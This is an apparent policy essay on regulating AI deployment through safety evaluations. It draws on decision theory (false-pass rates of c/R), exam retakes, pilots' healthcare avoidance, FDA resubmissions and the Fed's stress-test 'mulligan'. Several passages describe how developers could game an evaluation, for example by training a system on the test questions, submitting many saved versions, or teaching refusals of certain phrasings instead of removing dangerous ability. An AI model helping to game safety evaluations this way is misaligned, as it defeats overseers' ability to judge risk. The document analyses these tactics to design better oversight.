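*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) shows that a regulator should set the false-pass rate at c/R if it wants to avoid any expected loss and has no idea how many applicants are bad. A stricter test would turn away good products without deterring any more bad ones. Tetenov argues that such pessimism can be reasonable because bad ideas are nearly unlimited. For example, anyone could invent thousands of worthless school reforms, and some would pass a trial by luck. A regulator that expects at least some good applicants should be a little more lenient. However, a regulator can't observe the applicants its test deters, so it may underestimate how many would apply if it relaxed the test.

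Bates and colleagues generalise this by letting the reward depend on the strength of the evidence. The regulator caps what the applicant may earn and raises the cap for better results. They call such a contract incentive-aligned if the average cap for a bad product is no more than the cost of the trial. They prove that these contracts, and no others, give the best worst-case result to a regulator that doesn't know the mix of applicants. If approval is worth at most R and a company with a good product can choose among all such contracts, it will pick an all-or-nothing test with a false-pass rate of c/R, as in Tetenov's analysis.

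They then apply the condition to simplified versions of the rules at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States. The table shows the average profit from submitting a placebo if the final trials cost $50 million.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
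| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a strong result | 0.5% | −$45 million | About zero | $450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The last row is looser than the FDA's usual practice, though the agency approved the drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. The FDA also uses a lot of discretion, and the table is not evidence that any company has submitted a placebo. The table does suggest that a fixed standard is less of a deterrent when approval is worth more, which matters for AI because the most capable systems are likely to be worth the most.

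*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) lets the company choose how many people to include in its trial, at a cost per person. A company whose product is worse than existing ones runs the smallest trial allowed, since more data would make the product's weakness clearer. The paper also counts both of the regulator's errors, approving worse products and missing out on better ones, including those that companies never submit because they don't expect to make a profit.

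Under any given pass rule, companies apply only if their product's quality is above a participation threshold. Relaxing the rule lowers the threshold. At one level of strictness, the threshold equals the quality of existing products, so only companies with better products apply. A stricter rule would only discourage good applicants, while a looser one would admit some bad products but lose fewer good ones. The regulator should therefore never be stricter than this level.

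Relaxing the rule can raise the failure rate among good products that apply, because it draws in companies whose products are only slightly better than existing ones, and those products often fail. A regulator that looked only at this failure rate might conclude that the looser rule was hurting good products, even though fewer were being lost overall.

Hossain and colleagues check their model against public figures for the costs and revenues of cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines. In the model, the usual 5% significance level is about right for a drug with typical revenue in each group. For a cancer drug earning around $5 billion, the critical level is between 10% and 20%. The cost and revenue data are rough, and a match with the 5% convention doesn't show that companies decide the way the model assumes.

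These levels are much more lenient than those of Bates and colleagues, whose figures imply a limit of 0.5% for a drug worth $10 billion. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) gives about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large final stage of drug testing. Some of the disagreement comes from what each group counts as the cost of applying. Bates and colleagues count only $50 million for the final trials, because a company that was bluffing would choose cheap ones. Hossain and colleagues include research and development, which brings the typical fixed cost of a cancer drug to about $650 million.

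The relevant cost depends on when the company learns that its product is bad. A company deciding whether to start a project should count everything it will have to spend, while one that already has a bad product should count only what it has yet to spend. AI developers are usually closer to the second case because they have paid for most of the training before the final evaluation. If Orrin's 200-question test cost $100,000 per attempt and approval were worth $1 billion, the false-pass rate would have to be below 0.01% to deter a developer that knew its system was dangerous, whereas Orrin's assistant had a 1.3% chance of passing by luck.

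### When an applicant stops gathering evidence

Companies often gather evidence gradually and decide along the way whether to continue. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research while it and the regulator both watch the results. Neither knows at the start whether the product is good. The company applies for approval when the evidence is favourable enough and gives up when it is bad enough.

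If the company can request approval only once, it stops researching as soon as it has just enough evidence for approval. At that point the regulator expects no net benefit from approving the product. If the regulator can ask for more research after a rejection, it demands stronger evidence, and the company gives up sooner when early results are bad. Approved products then have better evidence behind them, but companies abandon more good products. A regulator that can commit to a standard in advance should be more lenient than one that decides as it goes along, because a lower standard keeps the company researching.

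In the model, a single take-it-or-leave-it request can be best for society as a whole when research is expensive enough. A standard fixed in advance is better when research is free and delay does no harm. AI evaluations are often cheap compared with drug trials, which favours a fixed standard, but delay may be very harmful, which favours the single request. So the model doesn't clearly show which arrangement is better for AI.

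The model also assumes that the company persists honestly, so all its results count. The company can keep results private without changing the outcome, as long as it can prove the ones it discloses and the regulator knows how long the research lasted. Otherwise, the regulator is like an evaluator that doesn't know how many versions a developer has tried.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) designs contracts for applicants who can stop testing whenever they like. The contracts use an evidence score that behaves like the gambler's winnings in the leaderboard example, so the probability that a bad product ever reaches level *a* is at most 1/*a*. A reward of *r* at level *a* therefore gives a bad applicant at most *r*/*a* on average, and the sum of these amounts over all levels must not exceed the cost of entry.

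With an entry cost of $10 million, for example, the regulator could allow sales worth $100 million when the score reaches 20 and another $500 million when it reaches 100. Each promise is worth at most $5 million to a bad applicant, so together they are worth no more than the entry cost. This arrangement would suit an AI system that a developer releases in stages. A bad applicant gains nothing by continuing to test, because earlier results stay in the score. But Chugg and colleagues assume that the product stays the same, so a developer that changed its system would need a new score, and the regulator would have to decide how many new scores to allow.

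### Developers who aren't sure

Deterrence works on developers that know their system is unsafe, but many AI developers don't know whether theirs is. A model might have dangerous abilities that nobody has found, and evaluations are run partly to find them.

Even slight doubt that a system is unsafe can make submitting it worthwhile. Suppose the regulator sets the false-pass rate at 0.5%, which is low enough to deter a developer that is certain its system is unsafe. Another developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its system is safe, and safe systems pass 90% of the time. Its overall chance of passing is 1.4%, so an attempt has an expected value of $14 million and costs $10 million. If many such developers applied and their estimates were correct, about 35% of the systems that passed would be unsafe.

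Tetenov proves that the c/R rule can still protect the regulator from an expected loss when applicants are unsure of their product's quality, but only under certain conditions. Test results must be related to true quality in a way that makes worse products less likely to pass, for example by following a bell curve around it. An AI evaluation that completely misses a danger doesn't meet this condition. The developer's benefit also can't rise at an increasing rate as quality improves. In Tetenov's counterexample, a company earns nothing from a bad product and ten times as much from a very good one as from a mediocre one. It applies with a product that is 90% likely to be bad, and the regulator expects a loss as a result.

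AI developers may well face payoffs of this kind. If the first company to release a much better system takes most of the market, a long shot can be worth taking even if it will probably yield nothing. Bates and colleagues' guarantee also covers risk-averse companies, which are easier to deter, but not companies that like gambles. A start-up about to run out of money might be one of these, since a failed application would cost it little that it wasn't going to lose anyway.

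### The cost of waiting

Under a strict gate, delay mainly reduces how much a pass is worth to an unsafe applicant. It does little to make each attempt more expensive, because the developer can't legally sell the system without passing and so loses no sales while it waits.

Suppose the unsafe developer would earn the $1 billion at $2 million a day for 500 days, after which a better system takes over, and each evaluation takes 30 days. The developer's first attempt is worth $37 million, compared with $40 million if the evaluation were instant. The developer should stop after 13 attempts because too little selling time remains. The delay therefore reduces the value of the right to keep trying much more, from $800 million to about $206 million.

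A slow evaluation can also make repairing a system a better choice than resubmitting it unchanged. Suppose a repair takes three months, as Orrin's did, and raises the chance of passing to 90%. After one failure, repair is worth about $680 million before engineering costs, and resubmission is worth about $180 million. If the evaluation took one day, the figures would be roughly $805 million and $760 million, so even a modest engineering bill could make resubmission the better choice. These figures assume that the developer can't do both at once. A company that keeps resubmitting the old version while its engineers work on a new one gives up much less by repairing it.

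Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that waits for the result gives up sales it could have made in the meantime, so delay adds to the cost of applying. The reward for passing, R, is also smaller than under a mandatory scheme, because it is only what a pass adds to sales, reputation or protection in court. Developers of safe systems may therefore choose not to apply.

### Reputation and liability

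All these examples assume that the developer keeps the full value of approval even if its system later hurts people. Critics of strict gates can reasonably object that lawsuits and lost customers would reduce that value. Hossain and colleagues similarly argue that an ineffective drug would rarely earn blockbuster revenue, because the market and later monitoring would generally expose it.

If an unsafe system costs its developer an average of D in lawsuits and lost sales after approval, an attempt is worth p(R − D) − c. In the original example, this is negative only if D is more than $800 million, which is four-fifths of the value of approval. If there were only a 50% chance that anyone traced the harm to the developer, the loss in those cases would have to exceed $1.6 billion.

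Liability can do better than this in theory. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, find that if a company pays for all the harm its product causes and receives all the benefits, it makes the best decisions for society without an approval rule. They suggest that liability helps explain why regulators certify aircraft much faster than they approve drugs. Testing the Boeing 737 MAX for certification took less than two years, while drugs take about twelve years from pre-clinical testing to approval. The example is awkward, though, because two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

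But AI companies may not pay for all the harm they cause, because a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover. Beyond that limit, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. Full liability can also be too strong a deterrent when a product brings large benefits to people who don't pay for it. In that case, Henry and colleagues recommend shielding the company from liability and using a lenient approval standard instead.

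Correcting a mistake after release may also be difficult. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities whose harm becomes clearer only after they begin, when they are hard to undo. An AI developer can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

There is little direct evidence on how much reputation restrains AI developers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) argues that a good safety record probably helps a company attract staff and customers, and that safety work reduces the risk of a damaging incident. The paper counts 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, nine of them on safety evaluations. This suggests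 that the companies see some value in safety research, but it is not evidence that they would hold back a valuable system to protect their reputation.

Loss of reputation may be a more effective penalty for a failed evaluation than for a later accident. If the evaluator publishes a failure and the shares of a $100 billion company fall by just 0.05%, the company loses $50 million in market value, more than the $42 million penalty that made blind retries unprofitable. But investors might not react at all, and they can't react to a failure that the developer keeps secret.

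## How do people respond to repeated eligibility tests, and how do developers differ?

The models above predict that applicants will keep trying when an attempt takes few resources and the reward for passing is large. There is little data yet on whether AI developers do this, but exam candidates, benefit claimants and pilots have faced repeated eligibility tests for decades, and many of them try again. Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues (2007), in *Retesting in selection*, cite earlier studies in which as many as 25% to 50% of applicants to employers and educational institutions took a cognitive ability test more than once.

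A regulator needs to know why applicants do better on later attempts. An applicant may have learned something, had better luck, had enough money to keep trying, or worked out what to hide.

### Exam candidates who try again

People who retake a test usually score higher. *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* (2005) compares the same candidates' scores on their first and second attempts. The average rose by a third of a standard deviation on both a knowledge test and a situational judgement test, in which candidates say what they would do in a described situation. On a cognitive ability test it rose by half a standard deviation, enough to move a candidate from the 50th percentile to about the 69th.

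The largest gain was on the reasoning test, where real improvement is least plausible because few people become much better at reasoning between two sittings. Some of the gain probably comes from familiarity with the format. Some comes from chance, because people who retake a test tend to be those who did worse than usual the first time.

Gains from familiarity with a test seem to stop fairly soon. Scharfen (2018) combines 122 studies of repeated cognitive tests, with 153,185 participants, and finds no further gains after the third test. The size of the gains depended on, among other things, the time between tests and whether the versions were equivalent. In *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002) studied 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs who retook identical tests. Their scores rose significantly on both the second and third attempts. The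 UK doctors described earlier kept improving for longer, presumably because they could study the subject between attempts.

*Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* reports two results that seem to conflict on whether the later score is more accurate. On the knowledge test, candidates' second scores predicted their later academic performance better than their first scores did. But among people with the same score, those who passed on the first attempt later did better than those who passed on the second.

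Suppose one candidate scores 50 and then 62, and another scores 62 on her first attempt. The first candidate has probably learned something, so 62 is a better guide to her ability than 50. But her earlier 50 suggests that the 62 was partly due to luck or practice. An examiner should therefore use the later score and also take account of the number of attempts. This might not hold for jobs in which persistence is itself useful.

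Retaking can also help people who started with fewer advantages. In *Better luck next time*, Frisancho, Krishna and colleagues used administrative data on Turkey's university entrance exam to estimate how much students learn between their first and later attempts. After adjusting for differences between students who retake the exam and those who don't, they found large gains, especially among less advantaged students. This is some evidence against the worry that retakes mainly reward families with money, although it doesn't show who could afford another attempt.

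Even so, students might be better off with fewer retakes. Krishna, Lychagin and Frisancho's *Retaking in High Stakes Exams* (2018) uses data from the same exam to model students' decisions. In the model, a limit on retakes makes every student better off on average before they know how they will do, and most are still better off afterwards. Each student has a good reason to try again, but when many do, they mainly raise the score that everyone needs to get a place.

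In February 2020, the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) program announced that from July 2021 it would cut the number of times doctors could attempt each part of the exam, called a Step, from six to four. USMLE said it wanted to protect the integrity of the exam and come closer to the limits that most state medical boards already imposed. The committee had also seen data showing that people who make more than four attempts rarely go on to finish the exams, find a training post and get a licence.

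These data suggest that the limit ends few careers. They don't show that the people it excludes would have been bad doctors. They are also partly circular, because a candidate on a fifth attempt may have been refused a licence under a state board's own attempt limit. D'Eon and Kleinheksel (2022), in *The Sky Should Be the Limit*, argue that attempt limits will not reduce disciplinary actions against doctors. Candidates who have used up their attempts can still get another if a medical board agrees to sponsor it, and the Georgia Composite Medical Board invites such requests in *USMLE updates its attempt limit policy* (2021).

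A regulator should welcome retakes by people who have learned the subject, and should usually allow at least one more attempt in case someone failed through bad luck. After that, more of the passes are due to luck and familiarity with the test.

### Claims for disability benefits

People qualify for disability benefits by showing that they cannot work. Their health may get worse between applications, so a refusal and an award two years later can both be correct. But if nothing has changed, a later success may only mean that the claimant got a more lenient official. Claimants with savings or a good lawyer can also keep applying for longer. A regulator should welcome a repeat claim if the claimant provides new medical evidence or points out a mistake, and be more suspicious of other repeat claims.

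Some people face a disability test and a fitness test at the same time. American pilots who are military veterans can receive disability payments from the Department of Veterans Affairs, but they also have to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that they are healthy. Gulf News' *5,000 US pilots suspected of hiding major health issues* reports that federal authorities investigated nearly 5,000 pilots on suspicion of concealing these payments. According to Fox News, some allegedly played down their conditions to the FAA while exaggerating them to Veterans Affairs. Prosecutors had charged at least ten pilots since 2018.

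The FAA had relied on pilots to be honest, and investigators found the mismatch when they compared the two agencies' records. RotorHub's *HAI calls for transparency and fairness in FAA pilot medical probe* cites a letter in which the FAA's deputy administrator said the agency had resolved about 2,550 cases and told some 60 pilots to stop flying until they dealt with disqualifying conditions. That is about 2% of the resolved cases. So most of these pilots seem to have been fit enough to fly, and those who hid something might have passed the test even if they had disclosed it.

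### Pilots who avoid the doctor

Other pilots avoid finding out that they have a problem. Commercial pilots need a medical certificate to keep their jobs, and a diagnosis can put that certificate at risk. *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour* (Hoffman, Patel and colleagues, 2023) compares two internet surveys that asked pilots whether they had ever avoided healthcare for fear of losing their flying status. In the American survey, 56% of 3,765 pilots said they had, as did 55% of 1,405 in the Canadian survey.

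The American pilots reported several kinds of avoidance. Fox News' *Pilots find it difficult to reach out for health treatment* reports that 45.7% had sought medical care informally. According to Practical Neurology's *Airline Pilots May Hide Medical Problems According to New Research Study*, 26.8% had misrepresented or withheld information and 7% had not disclosed a prescription drug. The researchers recruited pilots through social media advertisements and Air Force clinics, so the sample was not random. Pilots with a grievance may have been more willing to answer, while those with the most to hide may have avoided even an anonymous survey.

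| Group | Share who reported avoiding healthcare |
|---|---|
| US pilots, all types | 56% |
| Canadian pilots | 55% |
| US civilian pilots who fly for pay | 66% |
| US civilian pilots who don't | 44% |
| US military pilots | 72% |
| US flight attendants | 66% |

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a gap between paid and unpaid civilian pilots, which fits the idea that people conceal more when they have more to lose. *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* gives the figure for the military, and also finds that 42.5% of military pilots had withheld information during medical screening.

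However, *US flight attendant healthcare avoidance behavior* (Miranda, Hoppes and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,553 flight attendants and found that they avoided healthcare more than pilots did, even after adjusting for age and sex. The pilot's certificate therefore can't be the only cause of avoidance. Fear of losing pay could explain the results for both groups, since flight attendants have to meet their airline's fitness standards and can lose income if they are ill.

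Very few pilots who disclose a health problem lose their certificate for good, so the realistic fear for most is a long and expensive wait. According to FAA's *Fact Checking Medical Myths in Aviation*, about 0.1% to 0.2% of applicants who disclose a health issue and complete the process receive a final denial. That figure leaves out people who give up partway, and the agency concedes that getting approved can take a great deal of time and money. About 20% of mental health diagnoses lead to an initial deferral, during which the pilot has no certificate.

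The FAA's *Mental Health & Aviation Medical Clearances Aviation Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2024), from a committee of regulators, unions, airlines and doctors, recommended a non-punitive way to disclose mental health conditions. Another committee had found in 2015 that stigma, fear for one's career and fear of financial hardship discouraged reporting. The FAA then expanded training for its medical examiners and encouraged peer support, but the same problems remained in 2024. This suggests that reassurance is not enough while pilots who disclose a condition still lose months of work.

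Protecting people from the consequences of disclosing problems might do more to encourage disclosure. In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, a survey of 1,220 pilots, 28.3% did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate. But 54% said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that doing so would not affect their careers. Such a guarantee would be hard to offer in practice, because some pilots who disclose a condition will turn out to be unfit to fly.

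Some people have probably died because pilots concealed health problems. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimates that 5% of fatal accidents in 2015 in American general aviation (broadly, flying outside the airlines and the military) were related to health issues the pilot had not reported. The paper says this is probably an underestimate, though it doesn't show how many of those pilots withheld this information to protect their certificates.

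Avoiding the doctor is the behaviour a regulator should least want. Unlike a candidate who retakes an exam and leaves a record of the failures, a pilot who avoids the doctor leaves no record and goes without treatment that might have made flying safer.

### A system can be edited and copied

A medical student who fails an exam in June and passes in September is the same person with three more months of study. Orrin, by contrast, can test twelve saved versions of its assistant and keep the one that does best. It can also change how the assistant answers one type of question while leaving everything else as it was.

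An attempt is much harder to define for an AI model than for a person. The medical licensing exam counts attempts per person, and who the person is isn't in dispute. An AI regulator that allowed four attempts per model would have to decide whether a retrained version was a new candidate. The limit would have little effect if every retrained version started again from zero. But if later models inherited the failures of the first, a company might be barred from trying again even after thoroughly fixing the problem. Counting attempts per company avoids some of these difficulties, but it penalises companies with many products.

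A system can also improve at a test faster than a person can, and its gains can be more specific to that test. People's gains from retaking a cognitive test seem to stop at the third attempt because there is a limit to how familiar they can get with the format. A system trained on the questions could keep improving until it answers all of them correctly.

Companies can spread the cost of testing across products. If a company spends $20 million on evaluation staff and simulated laboratories and uses them for ten products, the cost is $2 million per product, while a start-up with one product would pay the full amount for it. A large company can also employ people full time to work out what evaluators look for. Exam candidates can hire coaches, but few have a full-time team.

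A developer can launch abroad while it waits, whereas most exam candidates and pilots can't easily work abroad in the meantime. In the earlier example, approval of an unsafe system was worth $1 billion, and each attempt cost $10 million and had a 5% chance of passing. If 40% of that value came from countries that don't require a pass, a domestic pass would be worth only $600 million, and the expected profit from an attempt would fall from $40 million to $20 million. The developer would have less reason to submit the unsafe system unrepaired, but also less reason to repair it. With one more attempt allowed, the most it could spend on a successful repair and still do better than by submitting the system unrepaired would fall from $850 million to $510 million, unless foreign customers also cared about the repair. Meanwhile the unsafe system would be on sale abroad, and some of its harm, such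 as cyberattacks, could easily cross the border.

### A developer can change its own gate

Exam candidates don't set the pass mark, but developers lobby the people who set theirs, and a developer whose deployment decisions depend on its own safety policy can rewrite that policy.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how this can happen. It sets out the safeguards the company's models need as they become more capable. It also used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't in place, but the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version is built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

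Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others pressed ahead with weaker safeguards, the world could end up less safe. This argument is serious, because a pause by one company does little good if its customers quickly move to a less careful rival. But any developer without a clear lead can make the same argument, and in a close race that could be all of them. Whether Anthropic pauses also now depends partly on how its competitors are doing, which no evaluation of its own model can measure. A medical student, by contrast, would be unlikely to be excused from an exam because another country had dropped it.

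The company made the change publicly, which counts in its favour. A company that kept a strict policy on paper and quietly interpreted it loosely would have been harder to criticise. The penalties in California's SB 53 also give companies a reason to remove promises they may not want to keep. A legal requirement that covered all competitors would weaken Anthropic's stated reason for the exception, at least where the law applied, but developers could still lobby for lenient rules.

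### Why developers may be easier to regulate

In other respects, AI developers are easier to regulate than exam candidates are to examine. Only a few developers are at the frontier, and everyone knows who they are. The UK doctors' exam had tens of thousands of candidates, and the examiners could know them only through their marks. An AI regulator could station staff at each leading company.

AI development also leaves much better records than studying does. An examiner can't find out whether a candidate learned anatomy or memorised old papers, but a developer normally has logs of what it trained a system on, when it saved each version and which tests it ran. A regulator with access to those logs could see whether Orrin removed the toxin material or only taught the model to refuse certain phrasings. The logs would be less useful if the company knew inspectors would read them and arranged its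 work accordingly.

An AI company would find it harder than a pilot to hide a problem, because dozens of engineers may have seen a worrying test result, while a pilot may be the only person who knows about their symptoms. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* notes that many countries have laws on when doctors must report an unfit pilot to the aviation authority. An AI regulator could similarly require or protect reports from staff and outside testers.

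Developers also return to the regulator with each new system, so a company that wasted the evaluator's time by resubmitting an unchanged system could face closer checks on its next one. This deters such resubmissions only if the company expects to stay in business long enough to submit another system.

A regulator can fine a large AI company for failing an evaluation instead of limiting its attempts. A medical board has to limit attempts because it can't sensibly fine a student millions of dollars, but a large AI company could pay the $42 million penalty that, in the earlier example, made blind retries unprofitable while leaving repair worthwhile. A penalty is often better than a limit because a developer that has fixed its system can still retake the evaluation.

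Having few developers leaves a regulator with little data. Administrators of the medical licensing exam could look at what happened to people who had failed four times. A regulator that sees a few dozen releases a year would wait a very long time for comparable evidence on whether systems that pass on the fourth attempt cause more harm. It will probably have to set limits on attempts by reasoning from theoretical models and other industries.

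### How much of the case for second chances applies

Much of the case for letting people retake exams is about fairness to the candidate. Someone who fails a licensing exam, perhaps because they were ill that day, can lose years of training and most of their future income. They may also have gone to worse schools than other candidates, and the Turkish results suggest that retaking helps such students catch up.

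When an AI system fails a safety evaluation, the loss falls on the company's investors and staff, and on people who would have benefited from the system. These losses matter, but the company can often sell another product, and investors can spread their money across several companies, whereas a student has only one career at stake. The company also agreed to take a commercial risk, while the people its system might harm usually did not agree to be put at risk.

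Some of the fairness argument also applies to developers. A developer whose system failed because of a grader's mistake should be able to get it corrected, whatever the rule on resubmission. It should also learn why it failed, and the evaluator should hold its competitors to the same standard. Small developers have the best claim to a cheap second attempt, since a false fail could close them down. But unlimited retries at full price would mainly help large companies, which is the opposite of what the Turkish study found for disadvantaged students.

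Even for people, fairness doesn't require unlimited retakes when others bear the risk. In the United States, candidates get four attempts at a medical licensing exam, and a state board must then vouch for them before they can try again. AI safety evaluations could similarly allow developers one automatic resubmission and require evidence of a repair before any more.

### Which findings should carry over to developers

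The finding that the same score means less on a second attempt should also apply to AI safety evaluations, probably more strongly, because a developer can choose among versions and tune them to the test. An evaluator that publishes a pass should therefore also publish the number of attempts.

Avoidance should also carry over to developers, and it may be the most important lesson from individuals. If discovering a dangerous ability means months of review, a developer has a reason not to look for it, just as a pilot has a reason not to see a psychiatrist. The surveys don't show how common this would be among companies. But pilots avoid care even though final denials are rare, which suggests that making deployment depend on evaluations could discourage testing even if nearly every system eventually passed.

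This complicates the earlier argument that a slow evaluation encourages developers to fix a failed system rather than resubmit it unchanged. The delay should fall on developers that resubmit unchanged systems. Developers that report a problem they found themselves should get a quick review, or they will have the same complaint as pilots.

The veterans' case suggests that a regulator could, with little effort, compare an AI developer's safety submission with its sales material and what it tells investors. Like the veterans, the developer has two audiences, since it wants customers to believe that its system is very capable and the regulator to believe that the system can't do anything dangerous. A company that advertises expert-level chemistry should have to explain why its assistant did so badly on the evaluator's chemistry questions.

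The plateau after the third test should not carry over to AI developers, because it reflects how people become familiar with a test. The exact limit of four attempts should not carry over either, because it is based largely on rules that state boards already had. The Turkish argument against retakes depends on competition for university places, and an AI gate has no fixed number of passes. The closest equivalent to those places is evaluators' time. If Orrin submits twelve saved versions of the same assistant, another company with a repaired system may have to wait behind all of them.

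The evidence that people learn between attempts applies least well to AI systems. A student who has improved at anatomy questions has usually learned some anatomy, because few people can pass a whole exam they haven't seen by memorising answers. But a developer can raise an AI system's score through gaming alone, so an evaluator should test the new version on fresh questions and also ask for evidence of what the developer changed.

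## What do companies do after a failed review?

A company that fails a review can change its product, collect more data about it, argue with the regulator, or try again and hope for better luck. Drug makers have done all of these for decades, and the FDA's files show how often another attempt succeeds.

### Drugs that the FDA refuses

When the FDA decides not to approve a drug application as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter. The letter lists the deficiencies and, where possible, suggests how to deal with them. The company can withdraw, ask for a hearing or resubmit. A resubmission has to address every deficiency in the letter. The FDA aims to answer within two months if the changes are minor, such as new wording on the label, and within six if they are larger, such as a new trial.

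Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, followed 302 drugs with active ingredients new to the US market, first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012. The FDA approved 151 of them on the first attempt. By June 2013, companies had resubmitted 87 of the other 151, and the FDA had approved 71 of those (82%): 55 on the second attempt, 13 on the third and three on later attempts. Companies had had little time to resubmit some of the drugs refused most recently, so the final number of approvals was probably a bit higher.

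The reasons for the first refusal suggest that companies don't win approval just by reapplying, though these numbers alone would be consistent with that. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the study's figures.

| What was wrong the first time | Drugs refused | Later approved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing or labelling only | 23 | 19 | 83% |
| Safety only | 39 | 24 | 62% |
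| Efficacy only | 48 | 15 | 31% |
| Safety and efficacy | 41 | 13 | 32% |

Refused drugs were most likely to win approval later when the company could fix the problem, and least likely when the drug might simply not work. For 11 of the refused drugs, death rates in the trials were higher on the new drug than on the comparison drug, and none of the 11 won approval during the study. The kind of problem probably wouldn't matter this much if later approvals were mostly luck.

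Sacks and colleagues don't divide the 71 later approvals into repair, new evidence and persistence, but their data give some idea of the split. The manufacturing cases are the clearest repairs, since a company that cleans up its factory has removed the problem the inspectors found. The safety cases are less clear because the company can't change the molecule. But it can often change the label or add a programme to manage the risk, so that fewer vulnerable patients take the drug and doctors watch the rest more closely. That lowers the danger if doctors follow the instructions.

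New evidence must account for many of the others. Twenty of the refused drugs had trials that measured success poorly, for example by checking patients too early to see the full effect. Eleven had trials on people unlike those who would take the drug. For 24 drugs, the FDA couldn't tell what the right dose was. Nobody had shown that these drugs were bad, and a better trial could settle the question without any change to the drug.

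The delays are consistent with some companies running new trials and others not. The median wait between the first refusal and approval was 435 days, which is long enough for some new trials, but the shortest was 47 days, which is almost certainly too short.

Persistence is the hardest response to identify, because companies rarely persist without also doing something else. The FDA refused flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women, in 2010 and again in 2013, then approved it in 2015. The approval followed further safety studies and a public campaign that accused the agency of neglecting women, and it came with a strong warning about alcohol. This history can support both the view that the FDA gave in and the view that it got the data it wanted.

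Still, repeating trials until one succeeds should work badly for drug companies, because earlier trials stay in the file. A company that gets lucky on its third trial has to explain the first two. Inconsistent results were a common reason for refusal. Twenty drugs did well on one measure and badly on another, and 17 worked in some trials, sites or groups of patients but not in others. Evaluators of AI systems would lose this protection if they saw only the latest score.

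Only one of the 222 drugs approved during the study, the painkiller valdecoxib, was later withdrawn for safety reasons. This is mildly reassuring about second attempts, but withdrawals don't capture less serious safety problems, and few patients had yet taken the newest drugs.

Sacks and colleagues argue that earlier and more frequent talks between companies and the FDA could prevent some of the delays. That advice may not carry over to AI. A drug company that knows exactly which outcome the FDA wants to see, such as longer survival, still has to achieve it, but an AI developer that knows exactly which questions the evaluator will ask can train its model on them.

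### Banks that ask for less

For most of the 2010s, American banks could turn a failing result in the Federal Reserve's annual stress test into a pass within days. The Fed estimated how much each large bank would lose in an imagined severe recession. It checked whether the bank would still have enough capital, roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, after paying its planned dividends and share buybacks. If not, the Fed could object, and the bank needed the Fed's permission for its payouts.

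From 2013, the Fed showed each bank its preliminary results before making a decision, and let the bank reduce its planned payouts once. Bankers and journalists called this the mulligan, after a golfer's free second shot. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs used it in 2014, Goldman, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley in 2015, and M&T Bank in 2016. These banks would have fallen below a required minimum under their original plans, but stayed above it after reducing their payouts.

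The argument against the mulligan is that a bank has little reason to make a modest request if it can reduce it later. It can ask for the largest payout it thinks might pass, see the Fed's figure, and then submit a plan that just clears the minimum. The Fed published the results of both plans, so a bank that did this faced slight embarrassment but not much of a penalty.

The argument for letting banks resubmit is that the second plan is safer. Money a bank doesn't pay out remains available to absorb losses, so the resubmission reduces the danger about as much as it raises the score. By that standard, it is a repair, even if it can be made quickly. Randal Quarles, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, also argued in 2018 that banks could plan more sensibly if they knew their results before deciding their payouts.

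With AI safety evaluations, the closest equivalent would be a developer responding to a worrying result by releasing the system to fewer customers. Resubmitting quickly does little harm when the developer has changed the thing the evaluator cares about.

The Fed could also object because it thought a bank's methods for measuring its own risks were poor, which no bank could fix quickly. Citigroup failed on these grounds in 2014 and passed in 2015. Santander's American arm failed three years running, from 2014 to 2016, before it passed in 2017, so trying again evidently wasn't enough by itself. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2016 that the Fed hadn't disclosed enough about how it reached these judgements. Without that information, it is hard for a bank to know what to fix.

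Weeks after Bank of America's 2014 capital plan passed the Fed's review, the bank discovered that it had been overstating its capital by about $4 billion, and told the Fed. It had to suspend its planned payout increases and resubmit, and in August the Fed accepted a plan with smaller payouts. The Fed could hardly have ignored the error, but the bank, like a pilot who reports a medical symptom, had put its approval at risk by reporting a problem.

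In 2020 the Fed largely dropped the numerical pass mark from its bank stress tests. A bad result now raises the amount of capital a bank must hold, so letting banks reduce their planned payouts after seeing preliminary results no longer serves much purpose.

### Chatbots that fail China's tests

China's filing system is the closest AI equivalent to these reviews. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024.

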